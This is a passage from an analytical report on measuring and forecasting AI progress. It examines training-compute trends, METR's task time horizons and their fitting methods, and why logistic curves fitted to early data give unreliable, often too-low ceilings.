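The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks as the run starts earlier. Their product is largest when the run length T equals 1/g. Epoch assumed that algorithms improve by 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar by 1.35× a year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, Epoch gave a range of 6 to 14 months. It expected leading runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

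Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on training time. Ho and colleagues estimate this progress at about 6× a year, which would shorten the best training length to 5.7 months. Growing 1.4× a year, training time would have reached that length in early 2026. The limit is also less strict than the formula implies, because developers can add new chips during a run or resume training an existing model.

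Once training runs stop getting longer, growth loses the 1.4× a year that longer runs contributed. It falls from 5× to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6× a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 5.2 months to 6.5. Two other figures provide a check because they exclude the effect of longer runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* put the growth of the computing power used in leading runs at 2.4× a year. A reasonable range after runs stop getting longer is therefore 2.4× to 3.6× a year, unless developers respond by building clusters faster.

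Such a slowdown would take years to see in the estimates. A year after growth slowed from 5× to 3.6× per year, the largest run would be a factor of 1.4 below the old trend. After three years, the gap would be a factor of 2.7, still within the error Epoch allows for its most reliable figures.

### Signs that growth is slowing or that the estimates are wrong

The strongest evidence that training compute had been mismeasured came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts how well the company's models predict text, measured before later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder,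 said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute needed to train Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

These models therefore advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute that Grok 4 had used about a year earlier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts. The figure is therefore not low because it leaves out part of the training.

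The word "most" allows for some larger runs. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and, after the announcement, roughly halved the amount of hardware assumed for their training. An error of that size is small compared with Epoch's widest band. But if outsiders overestimate the compute used for most of the recent models in a sample, the errors do not cancel out, and the fitted growth rate is too high.

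Anthropic's statement also exposes a weakness in the sample rule, which picks models by compute. A developer that reaches the frontier with less compute may never enter the sample. The 5× trend then describes the developers that use the most compute, who may not have the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed leading models are limited after early 2025.

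Operations are not quite a constant unit of training compute, even when they are counted correctly. Chips can do more operations per second when they store numbers with fewer digits, and Epoch doesn't adjust for this. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed of many chips, so the same hardware can perform twice as many operations in a day without doing twice as much useful work. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus models depended partly on which number format Anthropic had used.

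Chip supply gives a more reliable sign of slower growth because chip sales are better documented publicly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total capacity in operation grew somewhat faster than these quarterly additions, roughly tripling in 2025.

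If the largest run grows at 5× a year while new capacity grows at 2.5×, its share of new capacity doubles every year. That can't continue forever, though the share is still tiny. Epoch's reference estimate of worldwide operating capacity at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 16 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that capacity could perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

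Competition from other uses is a nearer constraint. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power, for all purposes, grew about 4× a year, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the two leading developers began with 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow no faster than the chip industry, and sustaining 4× a year would require total spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

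Developers are also using more of their computing for purposes that the size of a training run doesn't reflect, such as experiments on new methods and inference (running finished models). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew by 4.6× in a year, while general computing capacity grew by 2.6×. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that letting models use more computing on each task probably caused the faster growth of capabilities. Measures of training compute would not capture that growth.

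Reinforcement learning counts as training, but it weakens the link between the early stage of training and the final result. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well before reinforcement learning, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A database can also miss part of this training. Epoch records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model in a distinct phase) separately from its main compute figure, so that figure can depend on how a developer describes its training stages.

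### A bent line fits better than a logistic

On a logarithmic chart, the training compute trend for the largest models bends downwards. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch compared a simple exponential with an exponential whose rate changes once, an exponential that also jumps, and a hyperbola. It scored them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

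For all notable models, no other curve fit clearly better than a simple exponential. For the ten largest models, excluding the AlphaGo systems, an exponential with a single change of growth rate around 2018 scored 202, compared with 222 for the simple exponential and 262 for the hyperbola (lower is better). For the ten largest language models, a change of rate in mid-2020 lowered the score from 151 to 136. Epoch suggests that experiments before 2018 were small for the available hardware, so developers could expand them quickly. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

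Epoch did not test a logistic curve, but a short calculation shows that the bend was not the start of one. Training compute for the ten largest models grew at 6.9× a year up to mid-2020 and at 4.2× a year after 2018. If 6.9× is the growth rate without a ceiling, growth on a logistic curve slows to 4.2× a year when compute reaches 26% of its ceiling, because the percentage growth rate has then fallen to ln 4.2 / ln 6.9 = 74% of its initial value. Compute would then reach 90% of the ceiling in under two years, after growing less than fourfold. Instead, it kept growing at about 4.2× a year until at least 2024, a rise of several thousandfold.

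A logistic curve with a ceiling far above present levels would still fit, but over the observed years it would be indistinguishable from a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The known constraints also suggest a different shape, because limits on training time and chip production restrict how fast compute can grow without setting a maximum. When such a limit takes effect, the line keeps rising but less steeply, with growth slowing perhaps from 5× a year to 3.6× and later to 2.5×. Compute would level off only if spending also stopped growing and chips stopped improving. Epoch notes that the stock of chips could grow for years even if annual spending stayed constant.

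### When slower compute growth need not slow capabilities

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 6× a year. Epoch's study of training time used 3×, with a range from 2× to 6×. The table shows the growth of effective compute at each rate.

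| Growth of training compute | Efficiency growing 3× a year | Efficiency growing 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 15× | 30× |
| 3.6× a year | 11× | 22× |
| 2.5× a year | 7.5× | 15× |

In the right-hand column, cutting compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year lowers the slope of effective compute on a logarithmic chart by only 20%, from ln 30 to ln 15. If ECI points rose in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 11. A modest rise in the rate of algorithmic progress could fully offset this slowdown, and Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low compute figures to rapid algorithmic progress.

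The rate of 6× a year is very uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by only 1.9× a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods, and its largest runs were millions of times smaller than Grok 4's.

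Some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then depend on growth in compute, and would slow when that growth slowed. The calculation in the table treats algorithmic progress and compute growth as independent, so it may understate the effect of a compute slowdown.

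Algorithmic research itself also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling experiment compute with the same amount of labour makes progress 37% faster. If a chip shortage forced a developer to halve its experiments, progress would slow by 27% unless research labour, including work done by AI, grew by about 76%.

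## Measuring task time horizons and fitting a growth rate

METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, not what went into building it. Getting a growth rate from it takes two fits. The first estimates each model's horizon from its successes and failures on tasks. The second draws a straight line through the logarithms of many models' horizons against their release dates.

### From test results to a horizon

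For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It has 66 very short tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian report about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

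An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR models the chance of a pass, p, as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the odds of success:

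p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h the odds are even, so the model passes half the time.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks and 20% at 20-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, which are equally far from even odds on a logarithmic scale. The horizon, where the odds are even, is therefore midway between 12 and 1,200 minutes on a logarithmic scale, at √(12 × 1,200) = 120 minutes. The odds fall by a factor of 16 while the task length rises by a factor of 100, so β = ln 16 / ln 100 = 0.60. The model's predicted success rate at any other task length can be calculated from the horizon and β.

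| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

Results from 228 tasks never lie exactly on such a curve, so METR's program searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

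The horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the example, that is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so the same model has a two-hour horizon at 50% success and a 12-minute horizon at 80%. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar gap, with horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%.

This logistic curve describes a model's success across tasks, not growth over time. METR fits a separate curve for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth either.

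A model may reliably pass some tasks as long as its horizon and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, because the people METR hires have no background on the task. An employee who knew the code would often be faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task.

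### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step is the log-linear regression described earlier. If the model in the example has a horizon of 2 hours and a model released a year later has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled three times in a year, or once every four months. With more than two models, the slope of the least-squares line gives the growth rate.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR updated the estimates with TH1.1 in early 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the TH2 doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

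| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (170 tasks) | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| TH1.1 (228 tasks) | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | November 2026 update | about 110 days | not given |

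In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 10 if it doubles every 110 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. A quoted doubling time therefore means little without its starting date and set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original chart, but that chart showed seven months, and only the trend among recent models comes close to four.

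### The change of pace in 2024

On a logarithmic scale, the trend in time horizons steepens around 2024. METR's first report mentioned a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months, but according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported it. The speed-up looks sharper in TH1.1, partly because of the new tasks.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference. Time horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The fitted line became steeper because the early points fell and the late ones rose. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, over the same period. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a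 slightly different range of difficulty, and that the trend differs slightly as a result.

In the table, horizons on the old tasks doubled 1.9 times a year over the whole period and 3.4 times a year after the start of 2024. The new tasks raise the recent figure to 4.1. About two-thirds of the apparent speed-up therefore shows up on the old tasks, and the rest came with the change to TH1.1. The split is approximate because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and the long-run average includes the fast years.

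It is less clear that growth sped up suddenly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. Those figures suggest that the speedup was spread over two years. The reasoning models discussed earlier remain the obvious candidate for the cause, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can mark, as METR's tasks are. *METR Time Horizons* accepts this explanation and predicts on that basis that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute and can no longer expand so fast.

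The November 2026 estimate does not indicate a return to a seven-month doubling time. It is longer than TH1.1's 89 days, but a difference of 20 days is not evidence of a slowdown, because the two estimates use different tasks and models, and changing the tasks alone had shortened the recent doubling time from 109 to 89 days.

A forecast from January 2026 gives another check on the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from the five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5 and calculated that the long-run trend would take the record to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for the possible speed-up, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working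 week is 40 hours, the record reached Cotra's 80th percentile more than a month before the end of the year. The comparison is loose, because TH2 contains tasks that did not exist at the time of the forecast.

### Running out of long tasks

A model's time horizon is well determined when the model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. By early 2026 the leading models were failing too few of the longer tasks for their horizons to be well determined. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and METR had measured how long humans take on only five of those 31.

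METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper limit was high because hardly any tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail. Less than two weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its program that had penalised steep slopes and made every curve too shallow. The estimate fell to 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

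When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, it depends heavily on results from short tasks that have little to do with long work. For example, if a model passes 95% of one-minute tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer, the logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at 38 hours. If the model had instead passed 99% of the one-minute tasks, the curve would be steeper and would reach 50% at about 6 hours, so better performance on short tasks would have shortened its estimated horizon.

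Leading models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them makes the curve shallower. For METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

METR's note tests several other choices as well:

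| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve for success against task length | up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

Counting only private tasks guards against the possibility that a model saw the public ones in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The estimate drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this leaves out RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did very well. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The correction for task lengths addresses a more general problem, which is error in the lengths themselves. Barry estimates that 80% of individual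 human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest will therefore tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which pushes up the horizons of the strongest models.

Most of these changes lower the latest horizons but affect the growth rate much less. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling, a delay of roughly two months at the 89-day pace. If measured horizons double every 89 days for two years and the last one turns out to be 30% too high, correcting it raises the doubling time implied by the first and last models to 93 days. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions, often a factor of two in either direction.

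### Longer tasks and judgment in TH2

Kinniment and colleagues published TH2 in response to this shortage of hard tasks. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in TH1.1, which let METR report horizons of about a week. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If they are no more accurate than the expert estimates in TH1.1, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four, though errors on individual tasks partly cancel out across the suite.

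TH2 also includes open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgment and no program can mark the answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

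These results can't go on the same chart as the horizons. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and ratings from two points in time are too little data to estimate a growth rate. Judgment might be improving as fast as coding from a lower starting point, or much more slowly. The week-long horizon covers only work with a checkable result, so a forecast about automating AI research has to add an assumption about other work, such as choosing what to study next.

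### How much the minutes mean

In METR's straight-line fit, each tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in 2026 with data on 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart.

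Nguyen and Fithian checked the spline against task families they had left out of the fit. It predicted success better than their straight-line baseline on all twelve measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

The spline doesn't overturn the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. They also rescaled their own estimates of each system's ability, which don't involve minutes, to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the spline's horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be an accurate record of ability with a slightly inaccurate label on its vertical axis.

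The shape of the curve relating difficulty to human time matters more for tasks longer than those in TH1.1, because difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small gain in ability would raise horizons sharply. If they were much more difficult, horizons would seem to level off even if models kept improving at the same rate. Before attributing a bend in future horizon data to a change in the rate of improvement, researchers will need to rule out a bend in the relation between time and difficulty.

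Human time also predicts difficulty less well outside software. METR's later work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it also found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks involving video. Seven-fold gains in two different fields may not be comparable.

In a third check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the answer wrong and might have needed much longer. Accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10%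 in every version of the analysis.

An error can change the growth rate only if it grows or shrinks with task length, not if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, a typical professional would need longer for those tasks than METR's figures indicate, so recent horizons would be too low compared with early ones, and true growth would be faster than the fitted line. Overestimating the times for long tasks, as Barry describes, would have the opposite effect.

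### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

These checks all use METR's set of tasks. Naam instead compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI agents in their own work. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The horizons that Naam infers from the ECI for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long as those from the companies' data. The same conversion gives the best model of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's.

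Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, would imply. Whether the gap is widening matters more for curve fitting than its size, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of 80%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The figure comes from OpenAI's internal data, published in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). If the slope is 0.6, as in the worked example, 46% success on tasks of just under three hours implies a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. An 80% horizon of minutes is therefore compatible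 with finishing nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

The same curve helps reconcile Naam's claim with one that seems to contradict it. In September, OpenAI said in an earlier report with the same main title that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system with a 2.2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would pass about 19% of tasks lasting three eight-hour days, so it could do some of these tasks but would fail most of them.

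Even at 50%, a large gap remains between the horizon of about two hours inside OpenAI and the working week that METR reports for GPT-6 Astra. The most convincing explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored by a program, while real work depends on earlier conversations, unfamiliar code and the standards of colleagues. METR itself found that success is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. A single horizon for OpenAI also depends heavily on the mix of work, since Udinmwen reports that agents there succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. Models have also fallen short on real work outside OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of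 them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Another reply is that some of the tasks employees hand over are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or because the idea behind the task doesn't work. Impossible tasks lower horizons most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, the agent must pass 94% of the possible ones to pass 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon falls by about 90%, while its 50% horizon falls by less than half. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. METR's suite largely avoids this problem because people have completed most of its tasks, so comparing it with employees' tasks at 80% exaggerates the difference between them.

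If the share of impossible tasks and the slope both stay the same, the internal horizon remains a fixed fraction of what it would otherwise be and doubles just as often. To explain slower growth and a widening gap, the share would have to rise, or the other tasks would have to become harder for their length. That could well happen as employees learn to trust their agents. According to OpenAI's September report, its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the models improved quickly.

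A third reply is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal use. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the ECI in September. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates for the same models.

Naam therefore makes a strong case about how long current horizons are, but a weaker one about how fast they are growing. Reading a week-long horizon as a week of ordinary research work overestimates current systems, probably by more than a factor of ten. The evidence on growth covers only June to October at one company, and the tasks were changing while the models improved. OpenAI or Google could separate the effects of these two changes by running every new model on a fixed sample of internal tasks.

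## Checking whether the data can locate a ceiling

The straight lines fitted to training compute and time horizons have no ceiling, so they can't be used to date a slowdown. A forecaster who wants a date can fit a logistic curve instead and read off its ceiling, K, and its inflection point. The software often returns a value for K even when the measurements contain almost no information about it.

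### How little K matters at first

The ceiling, K, appears in the logistic equation only in the factor 1 − y/K. When a quantity is at 2% of its ceiling, this factor is 0.98, and doubling the ceiling would raise it to 0.99. An analyst would have to measure the growth rate to within about 1% to tell those two ceilings apart.

The table follows three curves that start at 1 and at first double every period.

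| Period | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

One logistic curve's ceiling is ten times the other's, but the curves differ by only 6% after three periods and 27% after five. Errors in AI data are much larger. Epoch AI gives even its most reliable compute estimates an error margin of a factor of 3, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half to more than five times its 12-hour estimate. The two curves do not differ by a factor of 3 until after period 8, when the lower one has already reached 72% of its ceiling.

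Errors partly cancel when there are many measurements, but the analyst has to estimate r from the same data, and a slightly lower r can produce nearly the same curve as a ceiling. An exponential that grows by 90% per period, instead of doubling, passes within 6% of all six points on the K = 100 curve from period 0 to period 5. If each measurement had a random error of about 10%, the analyst would need about five measurements at each of those six dates to detect the bend at two standard errors. With data from periods 0 to 3 only, it would take about 200 at each date. Even then, the analyst would know only that the curve bends, and locating the ceiling is much harder.

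Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is approximately

y ≈ K e^(r(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Early data can therefore determine a combination of K and t₀, but hardly either one separately. A ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doubling times, or about 13 months for a series that doubles every four months. Someone who is unsure of the ceiling by a factor of a thousand is unsure of the date by a little over three years.

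All this assumes that the curve is a logistic, and early data can't establish that either. In the logistic equation, the relative growth rate falls in proportion to y from the start. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the essay that preceded the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, points out that growth in other processes may slow later or more abruptly. Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme case, in which growth is exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect measurements could not tell them apart.

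A simulated epidemic in the same paper shows how this could happen. The population has two groups, one with 10% of the people and one with 90%, which differ in immunity and incubation time. Two versions of the simulation with different settings for the larger group produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge widely. Technology adoption could behave the same way if early adopters differ from everyone else. An analyst who fits a logistic curve anyway will get a ceiling, but it will come from the assumed equation rather than the data. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

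### Fitting simulated curves with a known ceiling

Simulations can test a fitting method because the researcher knows the true ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post from December 2025, John D. Cook used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate r of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. He picked 16 random times from a stretch of the curve starting at time −5, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the curve's values at those times, and used a standard program to estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch, with the stretches ending at different times.

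| End of the data | Share of ceiling reached | Range of fitted ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | program failed |
| 0 | 50% | program failed |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Taking more points from the same stretch did not stop the failures. One reader of the post tried a Bayesian method, which always gives an answer because it starts from a rough guess about each parameter. With 10,000 points from the earliest stretch, it placed the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling remained poorly determined.

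Cook's test is harder than many real cases. Its noise has the same absolute size everywhere, so at time −5 the typical error is seven times the true value of 0.007. Errors in compute and time horizons are closer to proportional to the value measured, which makes the early points more informative about r. Those points still provide little information about K, as the worked example with 10% errors showed.

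Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar test with five points on the same curve, the last at 27% of the ceiling. They used a Bayesian method and repeated the test 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They conclude that knowing more about the process helps.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. The method started by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The true ceiling is 1, the middle of that range, so the estimates would have averaged 1 even if the data had no effect on them. The standard deviation of the estimates rose from 0.14 to 0.19 when the growth rate was known. Combining this scatter with the average error gives a typical miss of 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. Knowing the growth rate removed the bias, but individual estimates were typically no more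 accurate.

### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Errors in an estimated ceiling are lopsided. Suppose a quantity follows the exponential 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, but the last measurement comes out 10% too low, at 28.8. The best-fitting logistic on a logarithmic scale then has a ceiling of roughly 160. If the last measurement is 10% too high instead, no logistic fits better than an exponential, and the program raises the ceiling, K, until it hits the analyst's limit. Chance alone can therefore produce a definite, plausible ceiling for a series that has none, and readers will find that result more interesting than a failed fit.

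Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, which on a logistic curve puts the inflection point at the present. When they refitted a logistic to a simulated epidemic as new cases arrived, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection occurred. Published forecasts have also been too low. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasters have also predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades while production kept rising, though not all of them fitted a sigmoid.

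Marketing researchers noticed the problem much earlier. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reported that the estimated number of eventual adopters was often close to the number who had already adopted when the data ended.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) measured how the bias depends on the share of the curve observed. The main experiment generated 10,000 artificial series for each cut-off, each with 50 annual observations and moderate noise. Wagenvoort fitted every series in two ways. The first method applies least squares to log(y/(K − y)) for different values of K, and suits the kind of noise in the simulation. The second applies least squares to the raw values. The table shows the estimates when the data end at 5% of the true ceiling.

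| Fitting method | Median estimate, as a share of the true ceiling | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed values | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Raw values | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

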